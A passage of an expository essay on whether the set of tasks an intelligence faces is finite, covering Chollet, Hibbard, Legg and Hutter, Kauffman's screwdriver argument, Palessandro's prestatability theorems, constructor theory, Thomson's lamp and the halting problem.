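Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation across the tasks that fit within human experience. "Universality" would extend it to any task that someone could practically tackle in our universe, and he rejects that as a goal for AI. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness, but even a very fit person couldn't survive on the surface of Venus.

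Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can solve packing puzzles in two dimensions and, with more difficulty, in three, but not in four.

Chollet concludes that a measure of intelligence needs a definite scope and that human tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He explicitly disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all systems on one absolute scale.

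Chollet doesn't say whether the set of human tasks is finite. It is finite if two tasks count as different only when human senses could tell them apart within a bounded lifetime, since a bounded body can receive only finitely many distinguishable sequences of signals in that time. But the phrase "human experience" has no fixed boundary. As Chollet notes, people today handle situations that no one met during human evolution, and they will presumably invent more.

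The narrower scope makes tests practical but leaves out abilities that people lack or fail to recognise. Chollet mentions the camouflage of octopuses, which is complex and adaptable but isn't usually called intelligent. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) uses Chollet's distinction to argue that humans are not general intelligences. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Narrow AI systems can recover passwords from the sound of typing and predict someone's age from an image of the retina, and he thinks no unaided person could learn to do either.

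### Hibbard's finite environments

Bill Hibbard would leave out environments that need unlimited memory. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he starts from Lloyd's limit of 10¹²⁰ bits, which grows with the square of the universe's age, and calculates that a limit of 10¹²⁴ bits would hold for a trillion years. He replaces Turing machines with programs whose maximum memory is known before they run. These programs can make random choices, but they can't use loops of unlimited length or functions that call themselves. A finite table of probabilities can describe how such a program moves between its states.

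This restriction lets an agent find the best explanation of its experience in finite time. Hibbard scores each program by 2^(−length) times the probability it gives to the agent's history. A program that stores the history and replays it gives that history a probability of 1. If that program is 500 bits long, its score is 2^(−500). Any longer program scores lower, because no probability exceeds 1. The agent therefore needs to examine only programs of up to 500 bits. There could be about 2^500 of these, so Hibbard doesn't offer the search as a practical method.

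Hibbard's set of programs is infinite, even though each program is finite, because a program's memory limit can be any size. The set becomes finite only if the same cap applies to every program. If each program's text and working memory together had to fit in 10¹²⁴ bits, there would be at most about 2^(10¹²⁴) environments.

A cap also excludes some simple rules. "Reward the agent whenever it has pressed left as often as right" is a short program for a Turing machine, which can keep counting forever. A machine with limited memory needs an additional rule for what happens when its counter is full. No agent in this universe would last long enough to fill a counter of 10¹²⁴ bits, so the cap only makes the mathematics less simple.

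### Bennett's finite vocabulary and Simmons's objection

Bennett defined a task by pairing incomplete descriptions with their correct completions, partly in response to the problem of the reference machine. Bennett argues that AI theory treats software as a mind separate from the hardware that runs it, as Descartes separated mind from body. A program's performance depends on what interprets it, so a claim about the program alone is subjective. Bennett therefore starts from the finite vocabulary of distinctions that a whole physical system can implement.

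Because that vocabulary allows only finitely many tasks, Bennett can treat them all as equally likely. Bennett's reason for doing so is that nothing in the environment favors one goal over another. Legg and Hutter couldn't give their environments equal weights, because infinitely many equal positive weights would add up to infinity.

In this theory, a system does a task by following a policy, a set of facts that every output must contain. In the earlier example of a device that registers only "door open" and "light on", the policy "light on" turns the input "door open" into the correct output "door open, light on". When several policies fit the examples a system has seen, Bennett recommends the weakest, meaning the one that permits the most statements, rather than the simplest. Bennett cites experiments in which choosing the weakest policy improved the rate of successful generalisation by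 110% to 500%.

Simmons (2024), in *A Reply to “Is Complexity An Illusion?”*, shows that some very simple tasks have no correct policy under this definition. Suppose a system must label a red box "red" and a blue box "blue". The vocabulary has four facts, two about the colour of the box and two about the label. Any combination of these facts can hold together here, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and none of them works. A policy that requires the label "red" also puts that label on blue boxes. One that requires both a red box and the label "red" gives no correct output for a blue box. One that requires nothing permits every wrong answer. Simmons proves that the other policies fail too, and confirms the result with a program that checks them one by one.

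A list of required facts can't express the rule "if the box is red, say red; if it is blue, say blue". Simmons suggests letting a policy consist of several statements, one for each label. This would solve the example if the vocabulary also ruled out boxes with two colours or two labels. Another possible fix is to add the fact "the label matches the box" and require every correct output to contain it.

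The objection casts doubt on Bennett's account of how systems learn tasks, since most useful tasks require different responses to different inputs. The number of tasks is still finite, whether or not each has a correct policy.

Bennett's restriction also makes the set of tasks depend on a system's body. A device that registers only doors and lights has no tasks about temperature, and adding a thermometer changes its set of tasks. Two systems with different sensors therefore have different sets of tasks, so their scores on those sets can't be compared directly.

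### The case for keeping the infinite set

Legg and Hutter reply to practical objections by separating a definition from a test. Mathematicians call an endless sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every kind. If they defined randomness by a particular set of tests, someone could construct a sequence that had a regular pattern and still passed them. Legg and Hutter think intelligence should likewise have the cleanest possible definition, which practical tests can then approximate. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), where they note that the measure is only "asymptotically computable".

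A system can score well on the measure by memorisation, even though the set of environments is infinite. A lookup table could copy AIXI's actions for the first T steps of every possible history, and it would be finite if the sets of actions and perceptions were finite. As T grows, the table's score approaches AIXI's, because rewards after step T add less and less to the total. A large enough version of Block's machine could therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter accept this kind of result, since they care only about how well a system performs.

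They also argue that a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. If such limits are unavoidable, every real agent already has them. If someone discovered a far more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Any particular cut-off would also be arbitrary. Hibbard says that a limit much larger than 10¹²⁴ bits would work equally well, but any limit excludes a game that needs even one bit more.

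Legg and Hutter exclude environments that no program can compute. Without this limit, the set would be uncountable, and some environments would have no finite description. The limit is less arbitrary than one on the number of bits, because the same environments are computable in all the standard general models of computation. But the length of the shortest program for an environment can differ between models, so the weights still depend on a choice of machine.

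For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest measures of complexity that take account of running time as well as program length. Such a measure could also give very little weight to environments like the counting game for 9^(9^(9⁹)). Suppose each environment's weight is divided by the number of steps it needs to run to the end. The original weights add up to at most 1, so all the environments that need more than 10¹²⁰ steps would together weigh less than 1/10¹²⁰. The set would still be infinite, but the environments that our universe could not run would hardly affect the score. However, environments that never end, such as a patrol that a robot must keep up forever, would have no weight.

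## Kauffman's screwdriver: whether the uses of an object can be listed

Legg and Hutter's set of environments is infinite, but an endless list could still include them all. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that nobody could make such a list of the tasks organisms face, because nobody can list the uses of even a screwdriver. If he is right, some future tasks are new in kind, and no amount of memory or practice would let a system meet them all beforehand.

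### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks the reader to name all the uses of a screwdriver. People can use it to drive screws, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, then rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman's premises are that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses, and that in general no algorithm can search for a new one.

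Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) explain in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* that an "indefinite" number of uses may or may not be infinite, but that nobody can know the uses in advance. Kauffman and Roli (2023) point out in *A third transition in science?* that nobody in 1690 could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection, and nobody knows what people will do with one over the next thousand years.

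Kauffman and his co-authors add that one use of an object doesn't imply another. An engine block can serve as a paperweight, and its sharp corners can crack coconuts. But someone who knew only that it held down paper couldn't deduce that it would crack a coconut, since a smooth lump of iron holds down paper just as well. Kauffman also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about the invention of the tractor. The engine was so heavy that it broke every chassis the engineers mounted it on, until one of them noticed that the engine block was rigid enough to serve as the chassis.

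### Affordances

Kauffman's uses are what psychologists call affordances. James Gibson introduced the term in the 1960s for what an animal's surroundings offer it, whether good or bad. A step, for example, offers a way up only to an animal with suitable legs. An affordance therefore depends on the object, its surroundings, and the user's abilities and goals.

One of Kauffman's examples is a man in Tokyo who lived in a tiny flat with a new baby and 2,000 books. He scanned the books into his iPad and sold them to make room. He then realised other people had the same problem, and started a business that scanned their books for a share of the resale price. Apple had presumably not planned for this use of an iPad, which depended on small flats, large book collections and a market for second-hand books.

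Researchers still disagree about what an affordance is. According to *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances*, the term has been ambiguous since Gibson proposed it. Some researchers treat an affordance as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Others treat it as a relation between an animal and its surroundings. The choice matters for Kauffman's argument. If affordances are dispositions, a steel screwdriver could already conduct electricity in 1690, and its uses existed before anyone discovered them. If they are relations, its use for shorting circuits began only when there were circuits and people who wanted to short them.

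### Unpredictable and unprestatable

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) applies the argument to evolution. Physicists usually begin with a phase space, the set of all states a system could be in. On a billiard table, the edges determine where the balls can go, so a physicist can specify every possible combination of positions and speeds before anyone takes a shot. A tiny error in measuring the first shot grows with every collision, so the physicist may still be unable to predict which of these combinations will occur.

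A system is unprestatable if nobody can specify even the possibilities in advance. Longo and colleagues think evolution is like this because organisms keep finding new uses for old parts. Fish use a swim bladder to stay at a given depth. It probably evolved from a lung that had let in water and so held both water and air. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in them. Similarly, jaw bones of early vertebrates became middle ear bones, and feathers that had kept animals warm later helped them fly.

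Longo and colleagues say that nobody could name all the new functions that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years, because nobody could list all the environments in which our descendants might live, or know that such a list was complete. They write that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

Their claim is about functions, not arrangements of matter. A program could list all 20²⁰⁰ (about 10²⁶⁰) possible proteins 200 amino acids long. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, use this number to show that the universe will never make more than a tiny fraction of them. Even if 10⁸⁰ particles each produced a protein in every Planck time, making them all would take about 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli give 10³⁷, but their own figures imply the larger number.) History therefore determines which proteins exist. But a single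 protein can speed up a reaction, carry a load or support a molecular motor, and Kauffman and Roli think nobody could list all such functions in advance.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Items don't need a natural order to be listed. A party host, for example, can write down the guests' names in any order. A computer could sort descriptions of uses by length and then alphabetically. In principle, it could print every possible string of up to 1,000 characters. Like Block's table, the printout would cover words nobody has coined yet, so it would contain every description of a use that anyone will ever write in English within that length.

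Kauffman and Roli partly answer this with Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library whose books contain every possible combination of letters. The experience that a reader brings to a book there distinguishes a meaningful one from a random one. Similarly, a clerk in 1500 could have found "clear the browser's cache" in the printout without recognising it as a task. People would still have to work out which sentences in the printout describe uses.

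The other premise is ambiguous. If "indefinite" means that nobody knows how many uses there are, the conclusion doesn't follow, since a librarian can list the books on a shelf without first knowing how many there are. If it means that nobody could specify the uses in advance, the premise already contains the conclusion. In the 2023 paper, Kauffman and Roli call their argument a conceptual demonstration, not a mathematical proof.

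In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, Kauffman and Roli make the stronger claim that the uses of an object don't form a set. According to one axiom of set theory, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Kauffman and Roli argue that nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. But the axiom doesn't require that anyone be able to find out whether two sets are identical. The programs that run forever form a set, for example, although no procedure can list them all.

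Kauffman and Roli also appeal to the axiom of choice, which implies that every set can be well-ordered. They argue that uses have no order. But the axiom doesn't require a natural order, and finite sets can be ordered without the axiom.

### Fifteen ways to group four states

These objections show only that Kauffman's argument is incomplete. The finite number of physical states is a positive reason to think that someone could in principle list all the uses of an object, because each use depends on only some of the differences between states.

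Suppose a room contains a screwdriver, a tin of paint and a door, and the only things that can change are whether the tin is open or shut and whether the door is open or shut. The room then has four states. Someone who uses the screwdriver to open the tin cares whether the tin is open and ignores the door, which sorts the four states into two groups of two. Someone who uses it to wedge the door shut sorts them by the door instead. Someone who wants to paint in private needs the tin open and the door shut, which separates one state from the other three.

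There are 15 ways to group the four states:

| Number of groups | Ways to form them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | All four states count as the same |
| 2 | 7 | Tin open, or tin shut |
| 3 | 6 | Both open, both shut, or one of each |
| 4 | 1 | Every state counts as different |

Any use that affects only the tin and the door depends on one of these 15 groupings, even if nobody has thought of it yet. The list also includes groupings with no obvious use, such as whether the tin and the door are in the same condition. Renting out a spear requires a larger set-up that includes fishermen and money. But if that set-up fits in a bounded region with limited energy, it also has finitely many states and groupings.

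The number of ways to group N things, called the Nth Bell number, grows quickly with N. Three bits have eight states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Four bits have 16 states and about 10 billion groupings. Seven bits have 128 states and more than 10¹⁵⁰ groupings, and the observable universe has not performed enough operations to list them all.

### Palessandro's theorems

*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) uses such groupings to give "prestatable" an exact meaning. The paper treats a large-scale variable as a coarse-graining. Temperature, for example, groups together all the microscopic states that have the same temperature. This raises two questions about the variables that people will need in the future.

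The first is whether someone can specify in advance a vocabulary of basic distinctions from which to build every description that might be needed. For example, "Is the tin open?" and "Is the door open?" are enough to distinguish all four states of the room. The vocabulary can be infinite, but a finite procedure must be able to produce every item in it, and each description may use only finitely many items. Palessandro calls a system with such a vocabulary formally prestatable.

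Palessandro's second question is whether a procedure can determine, for any item in the vocabulary, if it will ever become relevant. If so, the system is dynamically prestatable. In weather forecasting, this would mean determining whether temperature will ever be something a forecaster needs to know, rather than predicting tomorrow's temperature.

Palessandro proves that a system with finitely many states and fixed, fully specified rules is prestatable in both senses. It has finitely many groupings, so a vocabulary can include them all. Like Hibbard's programs with limited memory, the system must also repeat itself eventually, so someone could follow it until then and note every variable that became relevant. In practice the search could take more time, memory or energy than anyone has, and Palessandro allows that a finite system may therefore be "operationally unprestatable".

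The result changes if the number of states is infinite. An endless row of bits has uncountably many states and even more ways to group them. A vocabulary that a procedure can generate yields only countably many descriptions, so most of the groupings have no description. Palessandro doesn't regard this as a strong result, because most of the undescribed groupings have no apparent physical meaning.

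Palessandro therefore builds a system in which a complete vocabulary exists but nobody can determine which parts of it will matter. An observer watches one bit in an endless row and wants to predict its next few values. The other bits are hidden and never change. At each step, a controller either copies one of the hidden bits into the visible one or sets the visible bit to zero. If the next three steps copy bits 2, 5 and 2, the observer needs to know only those two hidden bits and the visible bit's current value. The questions "What is bit 1?", "What is bit 2?" and so on are a complete vocabulary, because no prediction requires anything else.

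If the controller copies bit 1, then bit 2, then bit 3 and so on, every hidden bit becomes relevant at a known time. Palessandro then replaces this controller with one that runs all computer programs in parallel, as in the procedure Achille and Soatto describe. It runs program 1 on the number 1, program 2 on the number 2, and so on. When a program stops, the controller copies the bit with the same number. Bit 7 becomes relevant if program 7 stops, and otherwise never does. A general method for determining which bits will ever become relevant would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

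The observer can still find out what happens at any given future step by running the controller up to that step. But if a bit has not mattered after a trillion steps, the observer may have no way to tell whether it ever will.

*From episodes to populations* suggests that evolution may contain a similar obstacle, because organisms change the conditions under which later organisms evolve. A strict version of the halting argument would require that evolution can carry out every possible computation, and the paper leaves open whether it can. It also accepts that people can sometimes predict particular evolutionary changes, just as they can prove that particular programs stop.

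Palessandro's obstacle requires a controller with unlimited memory. The first premise of the argument for a finite number of tasks is that a bounded region has finitely many states. If that is true, nothing in such a region is strictly unprestatable. A large finite system could still be unprestatable in practice, but it doesn't have to be, since the controller that copies bits in order is easy to foresee however many bits there are.

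### Whether uses are groups of physical states

Kauffman and Roli would probably reply that a use isn't a group of physical states. In *The World Is Not a Theorem*, they consider the objection that evolution is a path through the space of all the universe's possible states. They answer that choosing such a space requires already knowing which variables matter. A heart exists because pumping blood helped animals survive, so they think an explanation of hearts must start from the whole animal. They accept that someone can explain a new function physically once it exists, but deny that such an explanation would have let anyone foresee it.

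They also argue that nobody can define an affordance independently of the organism that uses it, or the organism independently of its surroundings. A screwdriver wedged under a door might be keeping out a draught or a burglar, and the door and screwdriver could be in the same state either way.

This doesn't rule out counting uses by counting physical states, because those states can include the user and the surroundings. If goals have a physical basis, someone worried about burglars has a different brain state from someone who feels cold. Kauffman and Roli suggest in *A third transition in science?* that the mind may be quantum, but a count of quantum states would cover that case too.

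Uses that depend on an object's history are harder to list. A perfect forgery could match a genuine banknote atom for atom and still not be legal money. Distinguishing them requires grouping histories instead of states. Garriga and Vilenkin argue that a bounded region also has only finitely many histories.

*Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman wrote with three physicists, counts possibilities in a similar way. It treats every configuration of a living system's parts as a possibility, even if it could never arise in practice. The paper concludes that biologists cannot write deterministic laws for the growth of biological complexity, but it describes as a stronger claim the view that no such law could exist even in principle.

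The stronger part of the reply is that nobody could tell from the list alone which groupings are uses. The list for the room includes "tin open, or tin shut", but a reader has to know about paint to see why that matters. The clerk in 1500 couldn't have picked out the grouping that separates laptops with a full browser cache from the rest, and even today nobody could write it down state by state.

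Kauffman and Roli say that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility". If so, their claim is compatible with Palessandro's theorem for finite systems. Every future use may correspond to one of finitely many groupings, even though nobody can tell in advance which groupings people will care about. Nobody could write or read the full list of groupings, so it can't serve as anyone's vocabulary. "Clear the browser's cache" was therefore new in kind for the clerk, even though the number of groupings is finite.

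The relevant distinctions can also change while people are trying to list them. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) represents tasks as functions on a finite set of world states, and groups together states that none of an agent's tasks distinguish. The set includes cultural states as well as physical ones. Language models help create the culture they describe, so even with a finite set of states, what has to be described keeps changing.

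### Conclusions about AI

Roli and colleagues use the argument to conclude that artificial general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine. They think general intelligence requires the ability to find new affordances, as when someone plugs a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape. They argue that an algorithm works with a fixed ontology, a set of objects, properties and relations that its designers have supplied directly or indirectly. It can combine these in new ways but can't add to them. They compare it to someone building with Lego bricks, who can make endless structures but only by joining bricks as their shapes allow, whereas someone with a knife and sticky tape has possibilities that nobody could list.

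Roli and colleagues' main example is a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But they ask how the robot would know that this property matters and that the block's position doesn't. If the solution needs several steps, and no single step brings visible progress, they think the robot could succeed only by luck or because someone had programmed in the relevant facts.

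This argument wrongly infers that no algorithm can find a new use for an object from the claim that nobody can list all its uses. People find new uses without a complete list, and a robot could also try something and check whether the coconut opened. Evolution produced the swim bladder without foresight, and Kauffman and Roli themselves say that "blind" variation and selection can seize affordances. Roli and colleagues reply that computer simulations of evolution have stalled because their digital organisms could exploit only what the programmers had put into the simulated world. But that limit comes from the simulated world, so it doesn't apply to a robot in a real kitchen.

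A fixed ontology may also be less restrictive than it sounds. A robot's camera delivers only patterns of pixels, but "hard", "sharp" and every other property that shows up in its pictures is a way of grouping those patterns. The human optic nerve also has a fixed set of fibres, so if a fixed set of possible inputs prevented a system from forming new concepts, people couldn't form them either.

Roli and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that deep-learning systems discover patterns nobody gave them. They answer that designers still choose the data and the measure of success, so the system never chooses its own goal. Their argument here rests more on goals than on the number of uses. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things can set their own goals, and algorithms can't, because living things build and maintain themselves. *Naturalizing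 relevance realization* argues that an organism has to decide what is relevant before it can apply any rule, and that no algorithm can fully capture this process.

Even if only living things can set their own goals, an AI system may not need to, because a person can supply the goal, for example by asking a robot to open a coconut. The robot would still have to choose useful intermediate steps, but Roli and colleagues don't show that this requires a body that maintains itself.

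They also claim that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, and not on the history of its internal organisation. A forum reply in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that language models have gigabytes of such history in the weights they learned during training. This answers the claim about history, but storing learned weights is not the same as self-maintenance.

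Roli, Succi and Kauffman (July 2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, applied the distinction between unpredictable and unprestatable to current AI, including large language models. They accept that people can't fully predict what these systems will produce and that the results can seem creative. But they hold that the systems are not unprestatable, because true novelty requires the space of possibilities itself to change in ways nobody can foresee. They find such novelty in evolution and human art. Musolesi (2026) draws a related distinction between the creativity visible in an AI agent's output and that of the process behind it.

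One reason to agree with them is that a language model builds its text from a fixed set of pieces, so a computer could in principle list every text it might produce up to a given length. The same is true of every novel a person could type. Kauffman and Roli used Borges's library to argue that a list of texts doesn't determine what they mean to a reader. If that means a novelist's work can still be new, the same should hold for a language model's text, since readers can find uses for it that nobody foresaw.

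Palessandro's definitions don't separate organisms from computers either. In a finite world, both are strictly prestatable. With unlimited memory, nobody can determine the controller's future needs in general, but that controller is itself a computer running programs.

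## Tasks that can be stated but that physics or logic rules out

People can describe tasks that physics or logic rules out, so a limit on the number of physical states might not limit the number of tasks. Three examples test this idea: building a machine that runs forever without fuel, switching a lamp on and off infinitely many times in two minutes, and writing a program that determines whether any given program will stop.

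### What makes a task impossible

In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch proposes that the most basic laws of physics are claims about which transformations can be caused and which cannot. Physicists usually use a starting state and laws of motion to predict what will happen. Deutsch thinks those predictions follow from deeper facts about what is possible.

In this theory, a constructor is anything that can cause a transformation and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and car factories are good approximations. A task is a set of pairs, each linking a permitted input state to a permitted output state. One of Deutsch's examples is {p → q, q → r, q → s}. A constructor for this task must turn p into q, and may turn q into either r or s. It may do anything with other states. This closely matches the tasks in the two-bit count that allowed several results and covered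 only some starting states.

Later papers pair attributes instead of single states, where an attribute is the set of all states that share some property. *Constructor Theory of Probability* (Marletto, 2016) gives the example of a traffic light with three lamps, which has eight states, seven of which have the attribute "on" because at least one lamp is lit. A device for the task "on → off" has to put out every lit lamp, whichever of the seven states the traffic light starts in, while a device for "off → on" needs to light only one.

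A task is impossible only if a law of physics forbids performing it ever more accurately and reliably. Accuracy is how close a device comes to the required result in one run, and reliability is how well it keeps its ability to do so again. Because no real device is perfect, *Constructor theory of time* (Deutsch and Marletto, 2026) calls a task possible if there could be an endless sequence of devices that come closer and closer to perfection. Occasional success doesn't make a task possible. Marletto notes that people sometimes roll a seven with two dice, but that doesn't mean a device could roll sevens as reliably as one likes under the rules of the game.

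The description of a task has to include everything the machine uses up. Suppose a machine's battery dies after a thousand runs. The thousandth run leaves the machine unable to repeat the task, so the machine was not a constructor before that run. The same reasoning applies to the 999th run and every earlier one, so the machine was never a constructor for that task. But the machine without its battery could be a constructor for a different task whose inputs include a charged battery.

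### A perpetual motion machine

The usual form of energy conservation is that the total energy of an isolated system never changes. Deutsch points out that this alone doesn't rule out perpetual motion, because one part of the system could supply energy forever while its own energy fell ever further below zero. Physicists must therefore add that energy has a minimum. In Deutsch's version, which needs no such addition, every task that would change the total energy of the things it acts on is impossible. This version also saves inventors more time than an explanation of why one design fails, since someone who knows only that an axle exerts too little torque may try another axle.

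The finite count of tasks includes many impossible ones. Two identical batteries, each full or empty, have four joint states. If a task specifies one required result for each state, there are 4⁴ = 256 tasks. If nothing else may change, energy conservation requires two empty batteries to stay empty and two full ones to stay full. One full battery and one empty one can either stay as they are or swap. That leaves 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 possible tasks. "Fill the first battery and leave the second alone" is one of the 252 impossible ones. Each of its starting states and required results is possible on its own, but energy conservation forbids filling an empty first battery while the second stays the same.

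Two impossible tasks can combine into a possible one. Charging an empty battery is impossible if nothing else changes, and so is draining a full one, but a device can do both at once by moving the energy from the full battery to the empty one.

Some requests are for a state that cannot exist. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism excludes magnetic monopoles, which would be isolated north or south poles. But the theory also predicts how a monopole would affect a detector, so a request to make one is clear, and physicists could check whether anyone had succeeded. If the theory is right, no possible physical state would satisfy the request. If we identify tasks by their acceptable results, requests for impossible objects are all the same task for a given starting state, because none of them has any acceptable results. To count them separately, we have to count descriptions, and only finitely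 many descriptions fit in the observable universe.

In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) conjecture that near every possible task there are impossible ones. This generalises a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Stirring alone, for example, can warm a container of water but never cool it. The conjecture is still imprecise because nobody has settled how to measure the distance between two tasks.

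Marletto and colleagues also review a single-photon experiment on tasks that are possible in only one direction. In the model tested, a device can repeatedly turn a definite quantum state into a less definite one, as accurately as one likes. It cannot do the reverse equally well, even though each step could run backwards. The photons behaved as predicted, which shows that one-way tasks are compatible with reversible laws. But the model is based on ordinary quantum theory, so the result is only weak evidence for constructor theory itself.

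### The universal constructor

A universal constructor is a programmable machine that could perform every task that any other programmable constructor could. Deutsch argues that one is probably possible. He starts with a robot that has hands like a person's. Engineers could program the robot to build any device they understand, and the device would then do the task. If some possible task were still beyond the robot, it would presumably require knowledge that only some non-human beings could create, and those beings could build a robot of their own. A machine that sent each request to the right robot could then perform both sets of tasks. Deutsch finds it implausible that a law of nature would forbid people and those beings from cooperating.

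This argument shows how to combine two robots, but it doesn't show that the process would ever end. If there were always another kind of being that could do something new, no finite machine would cover every task. Deutsch offers the argument only as a plausibility argument and conjectures that someone could prove its conclusion from the principles of his theory. In 2026 Marletto and colleagues still only expected such a proof to exist. They add that a universal constructor would have to find its own power and raw materials and repair itself, since the user would supply only a program.

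A universal computer cannot perform every kind of task. Deutsch sorts tasks into four kinds by whether their inputs and outputs are information or physical objects, and computation, which turns information into information, is only one of them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, that can carry out any computation a Turing machine can but cannot sustain any non-trivial self-copying pattern. This refutes the general idea that a world with universal computers must also have self-copying machines, but it does not rule out self-copying in our universe, where bacteria copy themselves.

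A universal constructor could still meet tasks that were new to it, because it needs a program for each task. Deutsch writes that explaining how almost any possible transformation could happen means explaining how someone might create the necessary knowledge. He also doubts that people are universal constructors, though he thinks they could build one. If a message from space told humanity how to perform some task, people might not obey it, or might not obey the next one.

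Deutsch's theory also counts a task as possible even if no one has the knowledge or wealth to perform it. But if the limits on energy and memory in an accelerating universe are laws of physics, devices could not keep improving forever. A strict reading of his definition of a possible task would then make most everyday tasks impossible.

### Thomson's lamp

In 1954 the philosopher J. F. Thomson described a lamp that someone switches off, then on after one minute, off after another half minute, on after another quarter minute, and so on. The intervals add up to two minutes. Thomson called a process with infinitely many steps in a finite time a supertask. He asked whether the lamp would be on or off at the end. He reasoned that it couldn't be on, because each time it was switched on, it was later switched off. By the same reasoning, it couldn't be off. He concluded that the task was impossible.

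The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied that Thomson had described the lamp only at times before the two minutes were up, which didn't settle whether it would be on or off at the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016), John Earman and John Norton later completed the description with a metal ball that bounces on a metal plate. The ball spends a minute in the air after its first bounce, half a minute after the second and so on, and comes to rest after two minutes. The lamp ends up on if the ball completes a circuit when it touches the plate, and off if it breaks the circuit instead. Since Thomson's description can be completed consistently in either way, it was incomplete rather than contradictory.

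"Completing" a task can mean either performing a final step or performing every step, and the two meanings agree for finite tasks. Some people object that Thomson's lamp is impossible because nobody can complete a series with no last step, but only the first meaning rules it out.

Physics is a greater obstacle than logic. After about 45 switches, a lever that moved one millimetre each time would have to travel faster than light. After about 150, the switches would be less than a Planck time apart. The Margolus-Levitin limit also implies that each halving of the interval doubles the minimum energy of the switch, so the energy required grows without bound. A real ball would stop bouncing long before reaching these limits, when its bounces became smaller than its atoms.

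A supertask in classical mechanics does not require infinite speed. In an example by Jon Pérez Laraudogoita, a moving particle hits the first of infinitely many particles in a row, which hits the second, and so on. Each gap is half the previous one, so all the collisions finish within a finite time, and nothing moves faster than the original moving particle did. But infinitely many particles of equal mass have to fit in a row of finite length, so their density must increase without limit.

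Garriga and Vilenkin argue that a bounded region has only finitely many distinguishable histories. If they are right, no measurement could distinguish a lamp that had switched infinitely often from one that had stopped after some very large number of switches. Asking for infinitely many switches would then add no task to the physical count, for the same reason that asking for a spin to point in an exact direction adds none.

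### Fitting an endless computation into a finite time

Relativity suggests another way to perform a supertask. The time between two events depends on the path a traveller takes between them, so two travellers who part and meet again can have aged by different amounts. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, one traveller can experience infinite time while the other waits only a finite time.

Suppose Bob has infinite time to run a program and will send Alice a signal if it stops. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, Alice's path can include an event that a signal could reach from every point on Bob's endless path. If she reaches that event without having received a signal, she knows that the program will never stop. No Turing machine can decide for every program whether it will stop.

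Physicists have several reasons to doubt that anyone could use such a spacetime:

- **Fuel.** In the simplest example, anti-de Sitter spacetime, Bob would have to keep accelerating and would need infinite fuel.
- **Noise.** In the same spacetime, the frequency of Bob's signals increases without limit on the way to Alice. Even the faintest thermal noise would eventually drown out the message.
- **Time travel.** Rolling a flat spacetime into a cylinder so that time loops back on itself avoids both problems, but travellers could then return to their own past.
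- **Naked singularities.** More complicated examples avoid time travel but contain "holes" that may be physically unreasonable. Every Malament-Hogarth spacetime also contains a kind of singularity that Roger Penrose conjectured cannot occur in any realistic universe.

Penrose's conjecture remains controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether our universe allows the trick.

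Bob would also need unlimited memory. Finite time is enough to determine whether a program with a fixed amount of memory stops, so infinite time helps only with programs that can keep using more memory, and running those would require an endless supply of matter.

Even if Alice and Bob succeeded, they could not answer every halting question. A checker that can tell whether any ordinary program halts cannot always tell whether a program that consults the checker halts. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) describes an endless hierarchy of such machines, each able to answer questions that none of the machines below it can.

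### Finite tables of right answers

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Deutsch stresses that logic alone doesn't determine which devices can exist, so whether a physical device could do this depends on the laws of physics.

The task must also require the device to indicate when it has finished. Deutsch and Marletto point out that otherwise a screen alternating between "yes" and "no" would count as answering any question, since it would show the right answer half the time.

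For programs of a fixed size, there is a finite table that shows which ones eventually stop. Consider Turing machines that use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a tape full of 0s. A machine with n working states needs two rules for each state, one for each symbol. Each rule either stops the machine or specifies a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, so there are 4n + 1 choices for each rule. There are therefore (4n + 1)²ⁿ machines with n states, and the table needs one bit for each machine to record whether it stops.

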